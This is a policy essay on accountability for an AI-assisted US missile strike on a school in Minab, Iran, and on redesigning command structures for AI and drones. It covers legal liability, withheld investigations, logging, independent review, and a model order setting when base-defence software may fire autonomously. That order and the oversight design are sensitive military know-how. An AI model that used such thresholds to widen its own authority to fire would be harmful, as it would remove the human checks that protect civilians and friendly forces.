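Command responsibility doesn't solve this problem. Woodcock and Dorsey reasonably argue that the analysts' warnings suggest commanders should have known about the danger. But Article 28 also requires a crime by a subordinate, and if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

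Dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, is a more realistic charge. Just Security explains that prosecutors would have to show only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently failed to perform it. An officer who was required to check the age of the intelligence but failed to do so could be guilty without intending to hit a school. The charge applies only to service members, so it could not be brought against a civilian manager who let the database go out of date.

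The case against the state is much stronger. The laws of war require attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. The United States argues that commanders may act on a reasonable belief held in good faith, but it is hard to call this belief reasonable when the building could not move, the change was about ten years old, and commercial satellites had photographed it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the strike could not be reduced to a "blameless mistake". Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if hurried, AI-assisted targeting becomes normal, governments may start to accept weaker checks as all that is feasible.

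Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites Iranian state media. State immunity and the American rule on combat claims will probably defeat most of these cases. Iran is also considering going to the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, but Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory.

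The same rule on combat claims would apply to a claim against Palantir. If a court applied the test in *Boyle*, the condition about warnings would matter most. Palantir has staff at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. If those employees knew that officers were relying on Maven to catch old data and that it would not, the company should have told the government. No public evidence shows that they knew. The case against Anthropic is weaker still, because nobody has shown that Claude contributed to the choice of target.

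### An inquiry without a report

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months by September. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

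President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks, and said in July that it might never be possible to say what happened. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The Army has been somewhat more open about an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait a day after the attack on Minab. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the Army briefed at least three of the families on its investigation in mid-November. The Army's report is not public either, and some relatives complained that it held nobody accountable. But they did get an official explanation, which the families in Minab have not received.

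Earlier cases suggest that publishing the Minab report might not lead to a trial. In 2015 an American aircraft repeatedly attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon published much of its investigation and disciplined 16 service members, but prosecuted none of them. It said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

### What investigators need

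After USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655, investigators used the ship's recorded data to correct the crew's mistaken account. An officer who approves a strike on the advice of AI needs an equally reliable record, which can provide evidence of either innocence or guilt.

For Minab, a useful log would show when someone last verified the building's label, which images officers opened, what Maven recommended, how long each reviewer spent and who gave final approval. The article in The Cove proposes a similar record after every strike that AI recommends, including the model used, its confidence, the evidence officers checked and any doubts about its training data. The log should also include relevant warnings in other databases. Otherwise, it could show that an officer acted sensibly on the information on the screen, but not why that information was wrong.

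Investigators also need the exact software that officers used. Palantir has changed Maven since the strike, so the current version might catch an error that the February version missed. Armed forces should keep a working copy of each version and its settings. They should also save the original outputs of language models, because the same prompt may produce a different output the next time.

The Asser Institute suggests storing logs on a blockchain, which makes later changes easy to detect. This would help if investigators suspected tampering, but it would not recover anything the system never recorded.

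Someone independent must then examine the evidence. The general investigating Minab came from outside Central Command, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads that command and ran the campaign, ordered the investigation. This arrangement may work for a junior officer's mistake, but it's less suitable when the causes may include the campaign's timetable or the Defense Secretary's staff cuts. An inspector general with a duty to report to Congress would be better placed to examine those decisions.

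Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. This slightly overstates the value of checking, which cannot help people already killed, but an armed force that never checks cannot know whether its software makes strikes safer.

### Congress and the civilian-harm offices

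The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the release of that report and other investigations into civilian harm. Negotiators were still combining the two bills in mid-October, and no final text was public by early December.

The House provision's deadline starts when the Pentagon completes the investigation, so officials can delay the report by leaving the investigation open. A fixed date would work better, with a classified annex for details that could help an enemy. The provision also sends the report only to a committee, so the public might not see it.

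The Senate bill's separate requirement to report AI incidents to Congress could reveal problems before a disaster if it covers near misses. If officers catch nine wrong recommendations for every one that leads to a strike, reporting only the strikes will leave out 90% of the errors. Congress should also learn about the other nine, because they show how often the software is wrong and how much depends on the people checking it.

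On 8 October more than 70 Democratic legislators wrote to Hegseth to ask about civilian deaths in Iran. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, had introduced a resolution in September to impeach Hegseth, partly over Minab and the removal of protections for civilians (DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

The Pentagon had expanded those protections after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. Bloomberg found that the Pentagon under Hegseth cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Hegseth also replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

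Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of the planning. At ten minutes a target, one person working ten hours a day would have needed about 17 days to review the first day's 1,000 targets, while the old team of ten could have finished in two. A reviewer might still have missed the school, but checking for civilians was that team's job, and the school had a brightly painted wall and a website.

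## How command structures would have to change

Central Command had people whose job was to look for civilians near a target, but it could bomb Minab without consulting them. A command structure settles in advance whom a commander must consult, what a subordinate may do without asking, and who can call a halt. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Petraeus and Flanagan, 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that future wars will go to the side that "best solves the command-design problem", even if its enemy has more drones. Petraeus is a retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. He and Flanagan expect drones to fight in formations as large as a battalion, and to keep coordinating with one another after an enemy has jammed their links to people. Nobody could steer such a formation in battle, so its commander would have to decide most of its conduct before launch.

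These formations barely exist yet. In the essay's main example, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in December 2024 with ground robots and drones, and no soldiers took part in the initial assault. But human pilots controlled the machines and coordinated them by watching shared video. The essay's claim that whoever waits for human approval will lose is too broad, since it fits close-in missile defence much better than planned strikes. Its point about command design doesn't depend on this claim, because even in a slow operation, a drone that loses contact will do whatever somebody decided in advance.

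### Intent or limits?

Western armies aim to practise mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to choose the method. NATO defines it as a style that "describes the 'what', without necessarily prescribing the 'how'" (quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*). The idea dates from the nineteenth century and entered American military writing in 1905, according to CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center*. The usual reason for it, given in the US Army's 1986 operations manual, is that too much centralisation slows an army down.

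Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to destroy a bridge by noon so that enemy tanks cannot cross. The lieutenant arrives to find the tanks already across and refugees on the bridge. A good lieutenant would leave the bridge standing and report back, because destroying it would no longer serve the captain's purpose. A drone given only the bridge's coordinates and a deadline would destroy it anyway.

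Language models weaken the contrast, because a model can read the captain's order and may work out that its purpose has lapsed. Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) note that staff now have to spend time programming a commander's intent into planning software by hand. They tested whether a tool could understand an intent that the commander had written freely. But a model that can infer a purpose might also infer that it should sink a ferry nobody mentioned, because tanks could cross on that too. A lieutenant might infer the same, but the captain has trained with the lieutenant and has some idea how far to trust their judgment. The Australian Army Research Centre similarly says that trust in each member of a team, including the AI, has to match that member's competence and reliability.

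A cautious rule would let software hold fire because of what it infers about a commander's purpose, but never let it use such an inference to attack something outside its written limits. An enemy who learned that drones spare bridges with refugees on them could stage a crowd on every bridge, and a ship may be lost if its gun delays firing. The rule therefore suits attacks better than last-second defence.

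Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that mission command cannot be automated because it depends on trust, experience and a commander's knowledge of the troops. They draw on two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In one, a team planning for the Pacific used an AI tool called Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, to produce a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players took 30 minutes to notice, and one of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." In the other, students wrote policy for a crisis with China without mentioning Taiwan, and the tool's output did not mention it either.

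The first exercise illustrates well how an early suggestion can anchor a team's thinking. The second is weaker evidence. The students had also missed Taiwan, and one omission by a model long since surpassed cannot show that software can't handle the unexpected. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence anecdotal.

A commander can use both kinds of order. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose squads have ground robots carrying mortars and attack drones. The captain could give intent to the squad leaders, who would turn it into limits for the machines. Petraeus and Flanagan want those limits to cover the area, time, permitted targets, forbidden actions, conditions for aborting and what to do if the link fails. In their example, a commander might let drones strike armoured vehicles in a particular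 corridor, but require a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school.

### A delegation order for a base under drone attack

Air defenders already work under orders that loosen or tighten their permission to fire. An order delegating authority to software would need more detail.

The base has radar, cameras, jammers and small interceptors, and lies beside a town. Attack drones approach at 40 metres a second, and the radar detects them 5 km out. An interceptor has to launch before its target comes within 1 km, so the defenders have 100 seconds. If an officer needs 15 seconds to check a drone and approve a shot, one officer can handle six drones that arrive together, and two can handle 12. The order therefore lets the software fire by itself only when more than 12 are coming.

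| | Level 1: an unidentified drone nearby | Level 2: up to 12 drones approaching | Level 3: more than 12 approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Track the drone and alert the duty officer | Jam drones within 3 km, and launch an interceptor once an officer has approved that shot | Launch interceptors by itself at small uncrewed aircraft below 300 metres that are heading for the base, but not over the town |
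| Who may raise the base to this level | Nobody needs to, because this is the normal state | The duty officer | The base commander, or the duty officer if the commander does not answer within 15 seconds |
| When permission lapses | It does not | After an hour, unless the duty officer renews it | After 15 minutes, unless the commander renews it |
| If a launcher loses its link to the operations room | It has no permission to fire | It holds fire until its crew takes over | It carries on for two minutes against drones within 2 km, then holds fire until its crew takes over |

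Anyone in the operations room may lower the level. A safety officer, who does not approve shots, watches the launchers and can stop them at any time.

The expiry time protects friendly aircraft if everyone forgets that the permission is still in force. If four friendly helicopters an hour fly low through the area, a base that stays at level 3 for an eight-hour night exposes 32 of them to launcher errors, while a permission that lapses after 15 minutes exposes about one. If an enemy sends a second wave just after the permission lapses, the commander can renew it in seconds.

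The entry for a lost link is a compromise. If launchers stopped as soon as they lost contact, an enemy could disable the defence by jamming the link, but if they carried on indefinitely, the safety officer could not stop them. The two-minute limit is slightly longer than the 100 seconds the defenders have to deal with one wave. A fixed base can also connect its launchers by cable and post a soldier beside each one. Neither is possible for drones hunting vehicles beyond the horizon, so the safer instruction for them is to stop attacking when they lose contact.

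An enemy might also create false radar tracks to push the base into level 3 while friendly helicopters are landing. The order should therefore require a second kind of sensor, such as a camera, to confirm that a swarm is coming.

An order that works against one threat can be useless against another. Jet-powered drones flying at 150 metres a second would leave the defenders about 27 seconds, enough for each officer to approve one shot. The threshold for automatic fire would then fall from 12 drones to two. Someone has to notice when the enemy changes its drones and rewrite the order, so each order should name the person who reviews it and state the assumptions behind its numbers.

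### Who can stop the system, and who sets its limits

The National Defense University, which trains senior American officers, has published a model that divides oversight in a similar way. Elise Annett and James Giordano proposed the model, called synthesised command (SYNTHComm), for the university's Institute for National Strategic Studies in 2025. Under it, designers write the system's basic logic, operational commanders set the mission's limits, and field supervisors stay in contact with the system and can halt it. The system must also signal an anomaly early enough for a person to respond, and record its decisions and its operators' actions.

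At the imaginary base, the designers would decide how the software tells a drone from a helicopter, the commander would choose the zones and times, and the safety officer would be the supervisor. The model's main weakness is its reliance on real-time contact. Annett and Giordano write that the chain of accountability must not fail at the moment of attack, but jamming is most likely then, and they do not explain what a supervisor who loses the link should do. The lost-link instruction in a delegation order fills that gap.

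SYNTHComm also leaves the system's limits to the commander who needs its results. A base commander who has just lost a hangar to a drone will be tempted to widen the firing zone over the town. Banks had to learn to separate the people who need results from the people who set and enforce limits. In 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, destroyed Barings Bank with losses of more than £800 million. He could hide the losses because he also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades.

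The military equivalent would let the base commander narrow the limits at any time, but only a headquarters outside the base could widen them beyond the written order. The safety officer also needs some independence. If the base commander writes that officer's performance report, the officer may hesitate to stop a defence the commander has just ordered.

A distant headquarters may set the limits on firing too tightly, because it suffers little if drones hit the base. It would have more reason to weigh both risks if its superiors judged it on drones that got through as well as on mistaken shots.

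### Cockpit or command centre

The US Air Force plans to buy more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft to fly with its fighters, and must decide whether the pilot of a nearby fighter or a command centre on the ground should direct them. In a 2024 CSIS study, Benjamin Jensen and three serving colonels recommend choosing by mission.

| Mission | Who should direct the drones | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking enemy fighters and air defences | The pilot leading the flight | The situation changes too fast for a distant headquarters |
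| Defending a wide area against aircraft and missiles | An air-defence commander, on the ground or in a radar aircraft | Ships, ground batteries and aircraft have to share out the targets |
| Striking supply lines | The command centre | The strikes have to fit a larger plan |
| Searching an area for mobile targets | The pilot | Nobody knows in advance where the targets are |
| Supporting troops in combat | A controller on the ground with the troops | The ground battle shifts constantly |

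The hard cases arise when the command centre and the lead pilot have good reasons to want different things. In one of CSIS's scenarios, fighters and drones are sweeping an area for enemy aircraft when the command centre learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The centre could send the drones to protect it, but the pilots would then continue at greater risk. If the lead pilot orders the drones to stay, the drones need a rule for whose order to follow. A delegation order could name one person who controls the drones at any moment, say who may take control away, and require a warning to the pilot before the drones leave.

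CSIS also imagines a single fighter leading ten drones. If each drone needs one decision a minute and each decision takes five seconds, the pilot spends 50 seconds of every minute on the drones and has ten left to fly and fight. CSIS proposes building mission profiles beforehand, which the pilot can assign as the threat changes. Even control from the cockpit therefore depends largely on limits that people on the ground set in advance. CSIS's scenarios are all fictional, and it calls for exercises to test them under stress.

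### Smaller headquarters and a different staff

Most armies still organise headquarters into separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and so on, a pattern that dates from Napoleon's time. Jensen argues in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) that headquarters have kept growing as war has spread to space and information networks, until coordination has become a problem.

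*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 CSIS report by Jensen and Strohmeyer, describes three designs for a smaller staff that would use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). A "networked" staff keeps the traditional sections and gives each its own agent. In a "relational" staff, several teams of agents draw up competing plans and the commander chooses among them. An "adaptive" staff steers planning agents, while other agents correct the plans to account for supplies, unit readiness and enemy movements.

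The report found the adaptive staff best in three scenarios of a Chinese attack, but no headquarters had tried it. The researchers held workshops with experienced officers, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to evaluate the three designs, and all three models picked the adaptive one. Language models' evaluations of a staff that itself runs on language models are weak evidence of how people would work in it. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, the company behind Donovan. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend that the Pentagon run several years of experiments in which rival designs face the same threats. Those experiments would be more useful than the report's ranking.

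The evidence is better that software can shrink one part of a headquarters. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied the exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to attack or dismiss a target. If all 20 people did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

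CSIS counts three to six people per small-drone strike in Ukraine. If software takes over flying the drone and watching its sensors, one team might run ten drones instead of one. The commander who approves the strikes would then have ten times as many decisions to make, with fewer colleagues nearby who might notice a mistake.

A headquarters that cuts its staff therefore has to assign some of the people it frees to test and monitor the software. In the exercises Probasco studied, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was recognising targets less well after the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. They would probably have missed the decline if they had trusted the tool completely. Wilcox and Metcalf want staff to make models fail in training before relying on them for real plans, so that officers know what failure looks like. Petraeus and Flanagan would treat software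 engineers, data scientists and jamming specialists as essential staff. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants people with such skills in fighting units as well as headquarters, and wants reporting systems that reward candour about problems.

Jensen and Strohmeyer also want officers who can take over when networks fail. Twenty people working by hand at the pace of 2003 could do about 1% of the work of 2,000, so a small headquarters needs to plan for fighting more slowly as well as for fighting without software. The plan might list the few kinds of target that staff will still process and suspend work on the rest.

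### What the Air Force's planning trials measured

In 2025 the US Air Force compared people with AI tools in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. In the second trial, companies had two weeks to build software that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, making it roughly 400 times as fast per plan. Major General Robert Claude said that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

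Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with that of people. The general's remark and this account may both be right, because human plans contain mistakes too. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, also by Henley, reports that in the third trial people took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were viable. The best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable.

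That result counts against the assumption that a human planner is the safe choice, but 97% was the score of the best of several tools. Air Force training also does not usually cover the problem used in the experiment, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), and this may have lowered the human score. The simulation did not fully model weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand.

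Producing thousands of plans is of limited use, because many would be wrong and no staff could read them all, so the software would also have to choose which ones to show. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. According to the official account, one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be wrong, and at 90%, 600 would be.

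The published results do not show whether officers caught the bad plans, which is the main thing a commander would need to know before relying on the tools. They also do not show whether the plans would have worked against an enemy who reacted to them, or whether the target data were right. With wrong target data, a tool could have drawn up a viable plan to bomb the school in Minab. The latest trial, in September 2026, put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and collected data on workload, but *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

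### When senior leaders can see everything

The same data that let a small staff work quickly can tempt senior leaders to control a battle in detail, as Simonetti and Tripodi warned. As early as the 1960s, President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers picked many of the targets for the American bombing of North Vietnam at White House lunches.

A general who made every decision for 40 companies, each facing three an hour, would have 120 decisions an hour and 30 seconds for each. Most would wait in a queue while the captains on the spot, who could have decided at once, did nothing. The captains would also lose practice at making decisions, which they would need when jamming cut them off from the general.

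Software need not have this effect. *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024), by the Washington policy group SCSP, suggests that AI could combine coherent direction from the top with quick local responses. CSIS contrasts Ukraine's Delta system, which front-line units helped shape, with systems meant to let a commander micromanage the whole force.

An article from the U.S. Army War College proposes giving each level of command only the information it needs. In its fictional example, a Ukrainian officer learns from an AI tool that a ravine may hide enemy artillery and requests a strike without seeing the full data, while analysts at headquarters are still working through it. This would keep junior officers from being overwhelmed by detail, but it would also remove information that might lead them to question the target. If the software filters out an analyst's old note about a playground as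 not essential, the officer won't know to ask about it. A better design would show a summary first and let the officer open all the data behind it.

Senior leaders should still make some small decisions, because a single strike near a border can start a war. Petraeus and Flanagan rightly want people to keep control of when to escalate, and a delegation order can specify in advance that only a senior leader may approve such strikes. For everything else, a general who dislikes what the drones are doing should change the written order rather than take over individual shots, because the change then applies to every unit and leaves a record. A Department of War article on mission command suggests similar restraint with human subordinates. It advises commanders to check, before stepping in, whether the original order was clear about its aim, boundaries and acceptable risk.

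### What the checks would cost

Written orders, testers and safety officers all take time, and critics of slow procurement would say the Pentagon already has too many checks. The Carnegie Endowment wants the department to encourage its people to accept more operational risk and to discard failures quickly. Petraeus and Flanagan point out that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while a revision of the Pentagon's core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months. Ukraine could update its software more than 30 times in that period. The US Army has begun to reverse the usual order, giving drones to soldiers first and writing doctrine from what they learn, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority*.

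The objection is much weaker against checks that people complete before a fight. Writing the base's delegation order uses none of the 100 seconds the drones take to approach. At level 3, the only delay the order adds is the time the commander takes to answer, which is up to 15 seconds. A safety officer who sees nothing wrong adds no delay.

Checks during an operation take time, as Annett and Giordano concede, but often less than the software has saved. If an officer needs five minutes to check a plan, then by the DASH figures a human plan would take 24 minutes including the check, and the best tool's plan about six. Skipping the check would save another five minutes, but in an air campaign against fixed targets that is not worth the risk of acting on any errors the tool had made.

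The critics' case is strongest on testing software updates. If a version lasts two weeks and testing takes three days, the unit loses about a fifth of the version's useful life. If testing takes six weeks, the unit is always three versions behind, and an update that would have defeated a new Russian jammer arrives after the Russians have replaced the jammer. Staff could test minor updates overnight against recordings of past missions, including known mistakes, and keep longer tests for changes to what a weapon may attack. Units at war will find ways around a six-week test, so the people who run the tests should work close enough to the front to finish them in days.
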